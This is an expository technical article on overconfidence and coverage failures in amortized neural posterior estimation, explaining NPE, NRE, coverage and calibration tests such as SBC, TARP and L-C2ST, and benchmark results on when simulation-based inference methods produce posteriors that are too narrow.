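# Overconfidence and Coverage Failures in Amortized Neural Posterior Estimation

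## What amortized posterior estimators do and what overconfidence means

Amortized neural posterior estimation is a statistical technique for inferring the unknown settings of a computer simulation from data. Scientists write a program that imitates some process, run it many times with different settings, and train a neural network on the results. The trained network takes a real observation and returns, in one pass, a probability distribution over the settings that could have produced it. The technique is a form of simulation-based inference (SBI), which researchers in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience use where classical Bayesian methods are too slow or do not apply.

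Scientists use the width of that distribution to decide which values they can rule out, but the width is often wrong. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) reports that when simulations are scarce, the standard method often returns distributions that contain the true settings less often than they should. This weakness also matters for AI safety, because some proposals would have neural networks carry out Bayesian inference.

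### A simulator and its posterior

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) gives the example of a program that simulates a falling feather. The program takes two unknown parameters, the strength of gravity and a drag coefficient, along with known quantities such as the height of the drop. At each short time step, it computes the drag from the feather's speed, its cross-section and the density of the air, and updates the speed and the distance fallen. It then randomly turns the feather and moves the air. Once the feather has fallen the full height, the program adds a random measurement error to the elapsed time and returns the result. The simulator is stochastic, so two runs with identical parameters give different fall times.

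Write θ for the parameters and x for the data. The prior, p(θ), expresses what one believes about the parameters before seeing any data. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability density of the data at given parameter values. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over parameters once the data are in:

$$p(\theta \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)}$$

The denominator p(x), the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. For the feather, strong gravity with strong drag produces much the same fall times as weak gravity with weak drag, so Delaunoy found it hard to tell from three measured drops whether both parameters were low or both high. The posterior has to represent this ambiguity, which a single best guess would hide.

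The difficulty lies in the likelihood. Call the random turns and air movements of one run z. To find the probability of a given fall time, one would have to add up every sequence of turns and air movements that could have led to it:

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \int p(x, z \mid \theta)\,dz$$

This is an integral over all possible executions of the program, and for realistic simulators nobody can compute it (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019, *The frontier of simulation-based inference*). Shorter time steps make the feather simulation more accurate but add more random draws to integrate over. Simulations of particle detectors can contain billions of such hidden variables. Running the program forwards is still easy, and each run yields one sample from the likelihood.

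Approximate Bayesian computation, an older method, draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the parameters whose output falls within some tolerance of the real data. Almost no runs qualify if the tolerance is tight, but loosening it typically makes the estimated posterior broader than the true one. Because the choice of which runs to keep depends on the real data, a new observation means repeating most of the work.

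### Neural posterior estimation

Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, proposed to fit the posterior directly with a neural network. In its simplest form, neural posterior estimation (NPE) goes as follows:

1. Draw a parameter vector θᵢ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θᵢ to obtain data xᵢ.
3. Repeat until there are N pairs. N is the simulation budget.
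4. Train a network with weights φ, which takes x as input and outputs a probability density q_φ(θ | x), to maximize the average log-density of the true parameters:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_\phi(\theta_i \mid x_i)$$

The output density can be as simple as a Gaussian whose mean and variance the network computes from x, but this is often too crude. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, give the example of a ball thrown with fixed force at an unknown angle. If it lands 13 metres away, the angle was either low or high, but not in between, and a single Gaussian would peak where the true posterior has a gap. Practitioners therefore often use a normalizing flow, a network that transforms a simple distribution, typically a Gaussian, into a more complicated one through a series of invertible steps. Because each step is invertible, the flow can draw samples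 and compute the density at any θ.

The network can learn to approximate posteriors even though the training set contains none. Drawing θ from the prior and then x from the simulator gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing x first and then θ from the posterior for that x. Each θᵢ is therefore a single draw from the posterior for xᵢ, even though nobody can write that posterior down. One draw gives very little information about a distribution, so the network has to pool the draws from many similar observations.

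To see what the training objective aims at, one needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true posterior p to the estimate q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(\theta \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(\theta \mid x)}{q(\theta \mid x)}\,d\theta$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Averaged over all the data that the simulator can produce, it splits into two terms:

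$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\phi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\big[\log p(\theta \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\big[\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\big]$$

The first term contains the unknown posterior but does not depend on φ, so it does not affect training. Step 4 estimates the second term. With unlimited simulations, maximizing the average log-density therefore minimizes the expected KL divergence. Papamakarios and Murray proved that in this limit the optimum is the exact posterior, provided the network is flexible enough to represent it.

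If anything, this limit favours underconfidence, because the KL divergence in this direction heavily penalizes an estimate that gives low density to values that are likely under the true posterior. For a Gaussian posterior and an estimate with the correct mean, the divergence is 0.81 if the estimate has half the true standard deviation and 0.32 if it has double. When the chosen family of densities cannot match the posterior, minimizing this divergence tends to give estimates that are too wide, as Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024) note in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*. Variational inference, a common alternative, minimizes the divergence in the reverse direction and tends to give estimates that are too narrow.

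Real training sets are finite, so the guarantee doesn't hold for them. Regier (2026) observes in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* that a flexible network trained on a fixed set of simulations can increase the objective without limit by concentrating density on the parameter value of each training simulation.

### Neural ratio estimation

Another method, neural ratio estimation (NRE), obtains a posterior from a classifier. Hermans, Begy and Louppe (2019), in *Likelihood-free MCMC with Amortized Approximate Ratio Estimators*, trained a network to distinguish two kinds of pairs (θ, x). In a matched pair, x is simulated at θ. In a shuffled pair, θ is drawn from the prior independently of x. The network outputs d, its estimate of the probability that the pair is matched.

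Matched pairs follow the joint distribution p(θ, x) and shuffled pairs follow the product p(θ)p(x). If the classifier receives equal numbers of each and trains with the usual cross-entropy loss, the best possible output is

$$d(\theta, x) = \frac{p(\theta, x)}{p(\theta, x) + p(\theta)\,p(x)} = \frac{r}{1 + r}, \qquad r = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)}{p(x)}$$

The second form follows from dividing top and bottom by p(θ)p(x). Here r is the ratio of likelihood to evidence, which is the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. Solving for r gives r = d/(1 − d), and the posterior is p(θ) × r. An output of d = 0.5 leaves the prior density at θ unchanged, and an output of d = 0.9 multiplies it by 9.

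An overconfident classifier produces an overconfident posterior because small errors in its output near 0 or 1 have large effects. For example, if the classifier returns 0.99 where the right answer is 0.9, the resulting factor is 99 instead of 9.

The shuffled pairs corrected a flaw in an earlier design, in which the classifier compared simulations at θ with simulations at one fixed reference value. Hermans and colleagues found that this gave poor results even on toy problems. Where neither value was likely to produce the observed data, there were no training examples, so the estimated ratio could take any value. Shuffled pairs cover every combination of θ and x that can occur. The method replaces NPE's density estimation with classification, which is often easier to train, but sampling from the resulting posterior requires an additional algorithm, usually Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

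### One network for all observations, or one for each

NPE and NRE as described so far are amortized. Simulation and training, which take most of the computation, happen once, and the trained network can then be applied to any observation that the simulator could have produced. This can save a great deal of computation. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues mention a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, with a separate Bayesian calculation for each to estimate carbon dioxide.

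Amortized training can seem wasteful to a scientist with a single observation, because most of the simulations will look nothing like the data. Sequential methods avoid this waste by training in rounds. The first round draws parameters from the prior and fits a rough posterior for that observation. Each later round draws parameters from the previous round's posterior, so that more simulations resemble the observation. NPE then needs a correction, because the parameters no longer come from the prior. Papamakarios and Murray, who introduced their method largely for sequential use, tried both approaches on a toy problem with one unknown. The amortized network trained on 10,000 simulations and gave good posteriors over a wide range of observations. The sequential version used 1,800 and was accurate only near the observation it targeted.

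Sequential training makes the result hard to check. One can test an amortized network on thousands of simulated observations with known parameters, using almost no extra computation. A sequential estimator is valid for only one observation, so each further test case requires a new round of simulation and training. Delaunoy regards testability as the most important advantage of amortization, ahead of speed. However, a shared network may fit any particular observation less well than a dedicated one would, a loss known as the amortization gap.

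### Credible regions and coverage

A posterior becomes a scientific statement when someone extracts a region from it: "gravity lies between these two values, with 95% probability." Many regions hold 95% of the probability, and the usual choice is the smallest. It consists of all parameter values whose density exceeds a threshold:

$$R_{1-\alpha}(x) = \{\theta : q(\theta \mid x) \ge \tau(x)\}$$

Here τ(x) is the threshold at which the region contains exactly 1 − α of the estimated probability, so α = 0.05 gives the 95% region. For the ball that landed at 13 metres, the region could be two separate intervals, one of low angles and one of high angles.

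The 95% is the estimator's own figure. To compare it with the truth, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, use the expected coverage:

$$C_{1-\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \in R_{1-\alpha}(x)\}\big]$$

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 when the true parameter lies inside the region and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of simulated pairs whose true parameter lies in the region. For the exact posterior, this share is 1 − α. An estimator is overconfident at a given level if its coverage is below 1 − α, and conservative if its coverage is at least 1 − α. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) calls an estimator conservative only if this holds at every level.

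Suppose the true posterior is Gaussian and the estimate has the right centre, but its standard deviation is only 0.8 of the true one. The estimator's 95% interval extends 1.96 reported standard deviations to each side, which is 1.96 × 0.8 ≈ 1.57 true ones. A Gaussian variable falls within 1.57 standard deviations of its mean about 88% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval has 88% coverage and misses the true value in 12% of cases instead of 5%. The nominal 99% interval has 96% coverage, so it misses about four times as often as it should. The relative increase in misses is largest at the high levels that scientists use to exclude parameter values.

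An estimator can lose coverage because its posteriors are off-centre as well as because they are too narrow. If the reported width is right but the centre is always one standard deviation off, the 95% interval covers only 83%. Low coverage therefore shows that something is wrong with an estimator but doesn't identify the fault.

Expected coverage is an average over all simulated data, so regions that are too wide for some observations can make up for regions that are too narrow for others. It also relies on the simulator being a faithful model of reality, and good coverage on simulations offers no protection when the simulator is wrong. For example, a strong gust might carry the ball farther than any simulated throw. Deistler and colleagues warn that neural methods can behave erratically in such cases and return a spurious answer instead of the very wide posterior one might hope for.

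### Why err towards caution

A posterior estimate can be too narrow (overconfident) or too wide (conservative), and many measures of accuracy treat the two errors alike. Hermans and colleagues illustrate this with one overconfident and one conservative approximation to the same posterior. A classifier trained to distinguish samples of each approximation from samples of the true posterior scored 0.7 on both, where 0.5 means that the distributions are indistinguishable and 1 that they do not overlap. Hermans and colleagues argue that the overconfident approximation is still worse for scientists, because much of science proceeds by ruling values out. Excluding a plausible value can send research in the wrong direction, whereas failing to exclude an implausible one does much less harm.

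Delaunoy and colleagues use dark matter to illustrate how an overconfident posterior could mislead researchers. In a common class of models, one parameter, the thermal relic mass, separates warm or hot dark matter (low values) from cold dark matter (high values). An overconfident posterior that favours cold dark matter could wrongly exclude the masses at which the sterile neutrino, a much-studied candidate for warm dark matter, remains viable.

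Delaunoy assigns one loss to rejecting a valid hypothesis and another to keeping an invalid one, then chooses the decision with the lower expected loss. If the loss from a wrongful rejection is 100 times larger, the rule is to reject a hypothesis only when its posterior probability is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. Consider the hypothesis that a parameter lies more than two true standard deviations above the centre of the posterior. Its correct probability is 2.3%, so the scientist should keep it. But if an estimator reports 0.8 of the true standard deviation, the same boundary lies 2.5 of the estimator's standard deviations from the centre, and the hypothesis gets a probability of 0.6%. The scientist therefore rejects it, even though the rule was designed to guard against wrongful rejection.

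The argument assumes that a wrong answer does more harm than one that is too wide. This is plausible for a physicist who can wait for more data, but less so for a health agency that must act on this week's estimate of an infection rate, where a uselessly wide answer may be as harmful as a wrong one.

Even in physics, a posterior can be too cautious. If the reported standard deviation is 1.25 times the true one, the 95% interval contains the true value almost 99% of the time, but it is also 25% longer and rules out fewer values. In the extreme case, an estimator ignores the data and always returns the prior. Laplante and colleagues point out that such an estimator has perfect coverage at every level, because the true parameters are draws from the prior. They also caution that existing methods for making estimators more conservative may go too far and leave posteriors too vague to be useful.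 Hermans and colleagues accept the point and recommend reporting coverage together with a measure of information, such as the average increase in the log-density of the true parameters from prior to posterior, which is zero for an estimator that returns the prior.

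## How to test an estimator's coverage, and what the tests miss

The true posterior is unknown for a realistic simulator, so we can't check an estimate against it. Instead, we can simulate thousands of datasets from known parameters and check how often an amortized network's credible regions contain those parameters.

### Counting inclusions

Expected coverage is an average over simulated pairs, so one can estimate it by counting:

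1. Draw n new parameter vectors θᵢ from the prior and run the simulator at each one to obtain xᵢ.
2. For each xᵢ, draw M samples from the estimated posterior q(θ | xᵢ).
3. Compute the estimated density at each sample and at the true parameter θᵢ. Record uᵢ, the share of samples with a lower density than θᵢ.
4. For each level 1 − α, count θᵢ as inside the credible region if uᵢ ≥ α. The share of pairs that qualify is the estimated coverage at that level.
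5. Plot coverage against level. The exact posterior gives the diagonal, an overconfident estimator gives a curve below it, and a conservative one gives a curve above it.

Step 4 works because the 95% region leaves out the 5% of estimated probability with the lowest density. If 30 of 1,000 samples have a lower density than the true parameter, then uᵢ = 0.03, and the true parameter lies outside the 95% region but inside the 99% region. Only the order of the densities matters, so the procedure also works for NRE, whose estimated posterior need not integrate to one. The pairs must be new because a network can concentrate density on the parameters it trained on, which would make its coverage look better than it is.

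Hermans and colleagues used a slower method, computing the density on a grid over the whole parameter space and searching for the threshold that encloses the right amount of probability. This was feasible for benchmarks with at most three parameters, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Each test pair is either a hit or a miss, so the standard error of the estimated coverage c is √(c(1 − c)/n). At 95% coverage this is about 1 percentage point for 500 pairs and 0.3 points for 5,000. An estimator that reports 0.8 of the true standard deviation covers 88% instead of 95%, which 500 pairs are enough to detect clearly, but they are not enough to clearly detect coverage of 94%. Deistler and colleagues estimate that reliable results need between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations.

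Simulating enough test pairs can take a long time. The slowest simulator that Hermans and colleagues used, a model of star streams around the Milky Way, takes about 39 seconds per run, so 5,000 test pairs take about 55 hours on one processor core. In a cosmology application, Laplante and colleagues had only 1,000 computationally demanding simulations and kept 100 for testing, which gives a standard error above 2 percentage points in the measured coverage. The test is therefore least precise when simulations are scarce, which is also when overconfidence is most common.

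### Simulation-based calibration

An older test, simulation-based calibration (SBC), ranks the parameters instead of their densities. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) sets out the procedure for any method that returns posterior samples. For each simulated pair, the tester draws L posterior samples of one parameter, such as the strength of gravity in the feather simulation, and counts how many are smaller than the true value. This count, called the rank, runs from 0 to L. If the estimator is exact, the true value and the L samples are independent draws from the same posterior, so the true value is equally likely to take any place in the order. A histogram of the ranks over many pairs should then be flat, apart from chance variation, for which the 2018 paper adds a 99% band. With several parameters, each gets its own histogram, as *Black-box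 Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) explains.

The shape of the histogram helps identify the fault. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that a ∪ shape means the posteriors are too narrow and a ∩ shape means they are too wide. For example, if the posteriors have the right centre but only 0.8 of the true standard deviation, the lowest and highest twentieths of the histogram each hold 9.4% of the ranks instead of 5%. A slope indicates bias. If the estimates are too low, the ranks of the true values pile up on the right. SBC checks calibration but doesn't correct it, which is why *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds the word "checking".

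One can rank other quantities too. Any function S(θ; x) that returns a single number will do, and by the same argument its ranks are uniform when the posterior is exact. Ranking the estimated density, S(θ; x) = q(θ | x), gives the values uᵢ from step 3 of the coverage procedure. Laplante and colleagues prove that expected coverage is therefore a special case of SBC:

$$C_{1-\alpha} = 1 - P(u < \alpha)$$

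The choice of quantity determines which errors the test can detect. In the feather example, strong gravity goes with strong drag. Suppose an estimator gets each parameter's distribution right but treats the two as independent. Both SBC histograms are then flat, but the density ranks are not uniform because the estimated joint region has the wrong shape. If the two parameters are Gaussian and perfectly correlated, the nominal 95% region contains the true parameters 92% of the time, and the nominal 50% region contains them 59% of the time.

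Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, trained a normalizing flow on 50,000 simulations from a four-parameter model of brain signals. With 10,000 test pairs, SBC on the individual parameters showed no error, but the coverage curve departed from the diagonal. SBC on single parameters can show the direction of a bias, and coverage can detect errors in the joint distribution, so it makes sense to run both, especially since they can share simulations.

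### Testing with samples alone

Some estimators return samples but no density, such as diffusion models, which turn random noise into samples step by step. To test these estimators, Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) proposed Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP) in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*. For each simulated pair, TARP picks a random reference point in parameter space and computes the share of posterior samples that lie closer to it than the true parameter does. For an exact posterior, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. TARP can be seen as SBC applied to the distance from the reference point, or as a coverage test that uses a ball around that point instead of the smallest credible region.

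Moving the ball makes the test stricter. Lemos and colleagues prove that an estimator equals the true posterior if the balls have the right expected coverage at every level and for every rule that places the reference point as a function of the data. Correct coverage of the smallest regions does not guarantee this. To show this, they built an estimator whose error depends on where the true parameter lies. Pooled over all simulations, the errors looked like those of a correct estimator, so the ordinary coverage curve followed the diagonal, but the TARP curve did not. With 500 simulations, they also used TARP to distinguish a slightly biased sampler from an exact one when reconstructing galaxy images with 256 unknown pixels.

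However, no finite test can try every rule for placing reference points, and TARP plots are easy to misread. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) interprets a curve below the diagonal as overconfidence and a curve above it as underconfidence. This is correct for coverage of the smallest credible regions, but not in general for TARP. If a posterior is too narrow, balls around the reference point that just reach the true parameter tend to contain either very few of the samples or nearly all of them. With a distant reference point and a posterior whose standard deviation is 0.8 times the correct value, coverage is 9% at the 5% level and 91% at the 95% level, so the curve crosses the diagonal. The supernova study's curve stayed close to the diagonal throughout, so the misinterpretation did not affect its conclusion.

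Regier points out a more serious problem, which is that two common errors can cancel. Write m for the estimated posterior mean in d dimensions, s for the reported standard deviation of each parameter and θ_r for the reference point. The average squared distance from the reference point to a posterior sample is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta-\theta_r\|^2 = \|m-\theta_r\|^2 + d\,s^2$$

TARP draws its reference points from the prior, so if the estimated mean lies farther from the prior mean than the true posterior mean does, the samples tend to be too far from the reference points. If the estimated posterior is too narrow, their average distance shrinks. An estimator with both faults can therefore place its samples at about the right distance, and TARP can miss the faults because it compares only distances. Regier suspects that this happens when the posterior is far more concentrated than the prior.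 On a galaxy-reconstruction task of this kind, standard NPE had the best TARP score of the methods compared, even though it was overconfident and had the lowest held-out log-likelihood.

### Why distance from the true posterior is not enough

On toy problems with a known posterior, researchers can measure how far an estimate is from the truth, often with the classifier two-sample test (C2ST). They train a classifier to distinguish samples of the true posterior p from samples of the estimate q, then check its accuracy on held-out samples. The best possible classifier assigns a sample at θ the probability p(θ)/(p(θ) + q(θ)) of coming from the true posterior. If the two distributions are identical, this probability is ½ everywhere and the expected accuracy is 50%.

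A classifier score measures the size of an estimate's error but not its direction. This is why the overconfident and conservative approximations of Hermans and colleagues both scored 0.7 on the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks one class above the other. Suppose the true posterior is Gaussian, and two Gaussian estimates share its mean, but one has half its standard deviation and the other has double. The best classifier is right 66% of the time for either estimate, because in both cases it must tell a Gaussian from one twice as wide. Yet the narrow estimate's 95% interval contains the true value 67% of the time, and the wide estimate's does so more than 99.9% of the time.

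Other measures, such as the KL divergence, give the two estimates different scores, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which error caused it. Distances are useful for ranking methods on benchmarks, but a scientist worried about excluding the true parameter value also needs a coverage curve.

### Estimators that ignore the data

A coverage curve isn't sufficient either, since an estimator that always returns the prior passes the test and also has flat SBC histograms. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that if an estimator uses only a summary g(x) of the data and correctly returns p(θ | g(x)), its ranks are uniform, however much information the summary discards. The prior is the extreme case, in which the summary discards everything. A feather estimator that used only the first of three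 drops could also pass, with any number of test pairs.

A neural network could plausibly fail this way because it usually has to compress a long data vector into a few features before estimating the posterior. If those features leave out information about the parameters, the posteriors are wider than they need to be, and the coverage curve does not show this.

TARP has the same weakness if the reference points do not depend on the data. Lemos and colleagues tested the prior as a posterior estimate on a problem with one Gaussian parameter and 50 precise measurements. The prior passed with random reference points but failed when they placed each reference point near the first measurement. They leave it to the user to judge whether the reference points need to depend on the data.

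Coverage should be reported with a measure of how informative the posterior is, usually the held-out log-likelihood, which is the average log-density that the estimator assigns to the true parameters of simulations not used in training. One of Regier's calibration measures for a Gaussian problem with 200 parameters is the reduced chi-square, the average squared error of the posterior mean divided by the reported variance, which is 1 if the spread is right on average. The prior and the exact posterior both score exactly 1, but their held-out log-likelihoods are −283.8 and −122.8. The difference of 161 is the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the prior, averaged over the data.

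For a real simulator, the exact posterior's held-out log-likelihood is unknown. Log-likelihood can therefore rank estimators, but as Zhao and colleagues note of such loss functions in general, it can't show whether the best one so far is close enough. It also combines accuracy and calibration in one number. An estimator with precise but overconfident posteriors can easily beat the prior on log-likelihood, so both measures are needed, the coverage curve to detect overconfidence and the log-likelihood to detect uninformative posteriors.

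Laplante and colleagues propose a measure of miscoverage that the prior does not pass. Let c(x) be the probability that the true posterior for observation x gives to the estimator's credible region. The ordinary test averages c(x) over observations and then compares the result with 1 − α. The new measure computes a penalty for each observation first and averages afterwards:

$$\mathrm{kl}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[c(x)\log\frac{c(x)}{1-\alpha} + \big(1-c(x)\big)\log\frac{1-c(x)}{\alpha}\right]$$

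The bracket is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions for whether the parameter falls inside the region, one with the true probability c(x) and the other with the stated probability 1 − α. It is never negative, so errors on different observations cannot cancel.

If the estimator again returns the prior, and the data are so precise that the true posterior is almost a single point, that point lies inside the prior's 95% region for 95% of observations. For these, c(x) = 1 and the penalty is log(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05. For the other 5%, the point lies outside, so c(x) = 0 and the penalty is log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0. The ordinary miscoverage is zero, but the KL-based miscoverage is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.0 ≈ 0.2.

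The measure, kl_α, never exceeds the expected KL divergence between the true and estimated posteriors, which NPE training minimizes when simulations are unlimited. Ordinary miscoverage never exceeds √(kl_α/2), so it is small whenever kl_α is small. But a value of zero at one level does not mean the whole posterior is correct, and a positive value does not show whether the regions are too small or too large.

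The new measure is hard to compute mainly because it requires c(x) for each observation separately, and c(x) depends on the true posterior. The ordinary test only estimates an average, so one true parameter per observation is enough. In their experiments, Laplante and colleagues estimate a related calibration measure, which compares the whole distribution of ranks with the uniform distribution for each observation. If the ranked quantity is the estimated density, this measure is at least as large as the KL-based miscoverage at every level. They compute it by density-ratio estimation, the same kind of task as in NRE, and use it to tune their training method. Its accuracy therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimated ratio, whereas the ordinary coverage test requires no second estimator.

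### Failures on rare observations

A scientist usually cares about one observation, and good average coverage is weak evidence of good coverage there. Suppose an estimator has 95% coverage on 99% of observations and zero coverage on the remaining 1%. Its expected coverage is 0.99 × 95% = 94.05%. With 500 test pairs, the shortfall is about one standard error, so the test can't reliably detect it. With 5,000 pairs, it is about three standard errors, but the coverage curve looks the same as that of an estimator that is slightly overconfident everywhere. If coverage on the other 99% happens to be 96%, the total is 95.04%, and no number of pairs will expose the problem. This matters most for surprising observations, because they are rare in the training data and are often the ones scientists want to study.

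The test pairs contain evidence of the failure, but averaging hides it. About five of the 500 pairs come from the bad 1%, and the estimator misses all five. If its coverage there were 95%, the chance of five misses would be about one in three million. The bad region is hard to find without knowing in advance where it is.

Zhao and colleagues' local coverage test turns this into a regression problem. One cannot measure coverage at a single observation by repetition, since each simulated observation comes with only one true parameter. But local coverage often varies smoothly with the data, so similar observations can stand in for repeats. For a single parameter, the test goes as follows:

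1. Simulate new pairs and compute for each the estimated posterior probability that the parameter lies below its true value. This is the SBC rank on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. For each of a grid of levels α, record whether the rank is below α, and train a regression model to predict this from x. Its output, r_α(x), estimates how often the true value falls below the estimator's α-quantile for data like x.
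3. At the observation of interest, average (r_α(x) − α)² over the levels. An exact posterior would give zero if the regression were perfect.
4. To see how large a value chance alone could produce, replace the ranks with uniform random numbers, retrain the regression models, and repeat many times.

Plotting r_α(x) against α shows what is wrong at that observation. A curve entirely above or below the diagonal indicates bias, and an S-shaped curve indicates the wrong spread. Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing the regression method with the lowest validation error, since the test's power depends on it, and correcting for multiple comparisons when testing many observations. The test takes a lot of computation because it requires retraining at every level and for every repetition. Linhart and colleagues consider the earlier local methods too computationally demanding to use in practice.

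Their own test, L-C2ST, adapts the classifier two-sample test so that it needs no samples from the true posterior. For each simulated pair (θ, x), they draw a second parameter from the estimated posterior for the same x, then train a classifier to tell the true parameters from the estimated ones, with x as an additional input. The best possible output is

$$d(\theta, x) = \frac{p(\theta \mid x)}{p(\theta \mid x) + q(\theta \mid x)}$$

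This is the same function as in the ordinary C2ST, but one classifier now works for all observations. The test for a particular observation draws samples from its estimated posterior and averages the squared difference between d and ½. Training more classifiers on randomly shuffled labels shows how large that average can be by chance. The estimator gives too little probability where d is above ½ and too much where d is below ½, so a map of d over parameter space shows whether the estimated posterior is off-centre, too narrow or too wide.

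Normalizing flows allow a faster version of the test. If the estimated posterior is correct, running the flow backwards turns the true parameters into draws from a standard Gaussian, so the classifier compares them with real Gaussian draws. The classifiers for the null distribution then don't depend on the estimator, so one can train them once and reuse them.

Linhart and colleagues compared the local tests on estimators that were wrong because they had been trained on only 1,000 simulations. On a benchmark with two parameters, the flow version of L-C2ST rejected every wrong posterior once it had 2,000 test pairs, while a version of the local coverage test based on density ranks needed about 5,000. On a benchmark with five parameters, the local coverage test never reached full power with up to 10,000 pairs. For the brain model, the coverage curve had only suggested an error, and L-C2ST showed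 that the error was largest for observations whose gain parameter lay near the edges of the prior. At one intermediate value of the gain, the estimated posterior was off-centre and too wide, which one would not assume from a failed coverage test.

A clean result from L-C2ST can also mean that the classifier is poor. A classifier that has learned nothing returns ½ everywhere, as a good classifier would if the posterior were perfect. On the five-parameter benchmark, adding training simulations lowered the L-C2ST score much faster than the score of a classifier with access to the true posterior, so L-C2ST understated the remaining error. In Regier's galaxy-reconstruction task, a classifier two-sample test scored near 0.5 for every method, although the methods' held-out log-likelihoods differed by as much as 85. Linhart and colleagues advise cross-validating the classifier before relying on it,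 and checking that its probabilities are calibrated. Local tests also need thousands of simulations beyond those used for training, which a scientist limited to 1,000 runs does not have.

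## What coverage tests have found in standard estimators

In a study released in 2021 and published in 2022, Hermans and colleagues measured the coverage of seven standard methods for simulation-based inference on seven problems. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Researchers had previously compared methods mostly by how close their posteriors came to the true one. The study took months of computation and started the search for more cautious estimators.

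### Seven methods on seven problems

Of the methods in the study, only NPE and NRE are amortized. Sequential NPE, sequential NRE and sequential neural likelihood (SNL) train in rounds for a single observation. SNL learns the likelihood and then samples from the posterior by MCMC. The study also includes simple rejection and sequential approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), neither of which uses a neural network. Sequential ABC perturbs the best parameters found so far and simulates again.

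The problems range from a toy example to research simulators:

| Benchmark | What it simulates | Inferred parameters | Time for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLCP | Four points from a two-dimensional Gaussian | Two of the five parameters that set its mean and covariance | 0.2 seconds |
| M/G/1 | Customers in a queue | Three parameters for arrival and service times | 0.2 seconds |
| Weinberg | Particle collisions that produce muons | Fermi's constant | 0.2 seconds |
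| Spatial SIR | An infection spreading across a grid | Infection and recovery rates | 9 seconds |
| Lotka–Volterra | Predator and prey populations over time | The two predator parameters | 19 seconds |
| Gravitational waves | The signal from two colliding black holes | The two masses | 9 minutes |
| Stellar streams | A star stream disturbed by clumps of dark matter | Dark matter mass | 11 hours |

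Hermans and colleagues tested budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each budget, they trained five NPE and five NRE networks and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new parameter-observation pairs, at credibility levels from 5% to 95%. For the other methods, they had to repeat the whole procedure, simulations included, for each of 300 observations per budget. With 300 observations, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points at 95% coverage.

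Overconfidence tended to be worse at small simulation budgets, for both amortized and single-observation methods. More simulations usually improved the log-density that the estimators assigned to the true parameters, but even a large budget did not guarantee conservative coverage. Each method did well on some problems, but a scientist with a new simulator could not have known in advance whether a given method would do well on it.

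The failures of ABC are more surprising, since a loose tolerance typically makes its posteriors too broad. Hermans and colleagues compared the full simulated data with the observation, so they lost no information to summary statistics. They suggest two reasons why the credible regions could still miss the true parameters. First, accepting simulations that only roughly resemble the data can shift the posterior as well as widen it. Second, ABC returns a limited number of samples, so the density estimate used to draw a credible region can be poor.

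### Why sequential methods did worse

In coverage tests, Hermans and colleagues found that amortized methods tended to be more conservative than sequential ones. Overconfidence was most prominent in single-observation methods with few simulations. These methods were designed for small simulation budgets, where one would expect sequential methods to have the advantage because they waste fewer simulations.

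Sequential training may reinforce its own errors. Suppose a network estimates gravity and drag from a feather's fall times, and the true posterior includes both strong gravity with strong drag and weak gravity with weak drag. If the first round wrongly gives the weak combination almost no probability, the second round will simulate almost no such feathers, because it draws its parameters from the first round's estimate. The network then trains on few examples in which the weak combination produces the observed fall times, and may give that combination even less probability. Correcting for the changed distribution of parameters only reweights existing simulations, so it can't supply the missing ones.

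This is a hypothesis, and the benchmark did not isolate the effect. Small training sets could explain part of the difference more simply, since they make amortized networks overconfident too. The sequential methods used ten rounds, so if the rounds share a budget of 1,024 simulations equally, the first network trains on only about 100.

It is clearer that amortized methods take less computing time to test. On the problems that both kinds of method could handle, evaluation took about 200 CPU days on average for an amortized method and about 2,800 for a single-observation method. Most of this time went into repeated training and simulation. For stellar streams, 300 repetitions at the smallest simulation budget would need 307,200 runs, which would take one processor core 140 days before any training. Hermans and colleagues therefore left out both astronomy problems for all the single-observation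 methods. Changing the network also takes more computation with a sequential method, because each new design requires new simulations, whereas amortized networks can all train on the same set.

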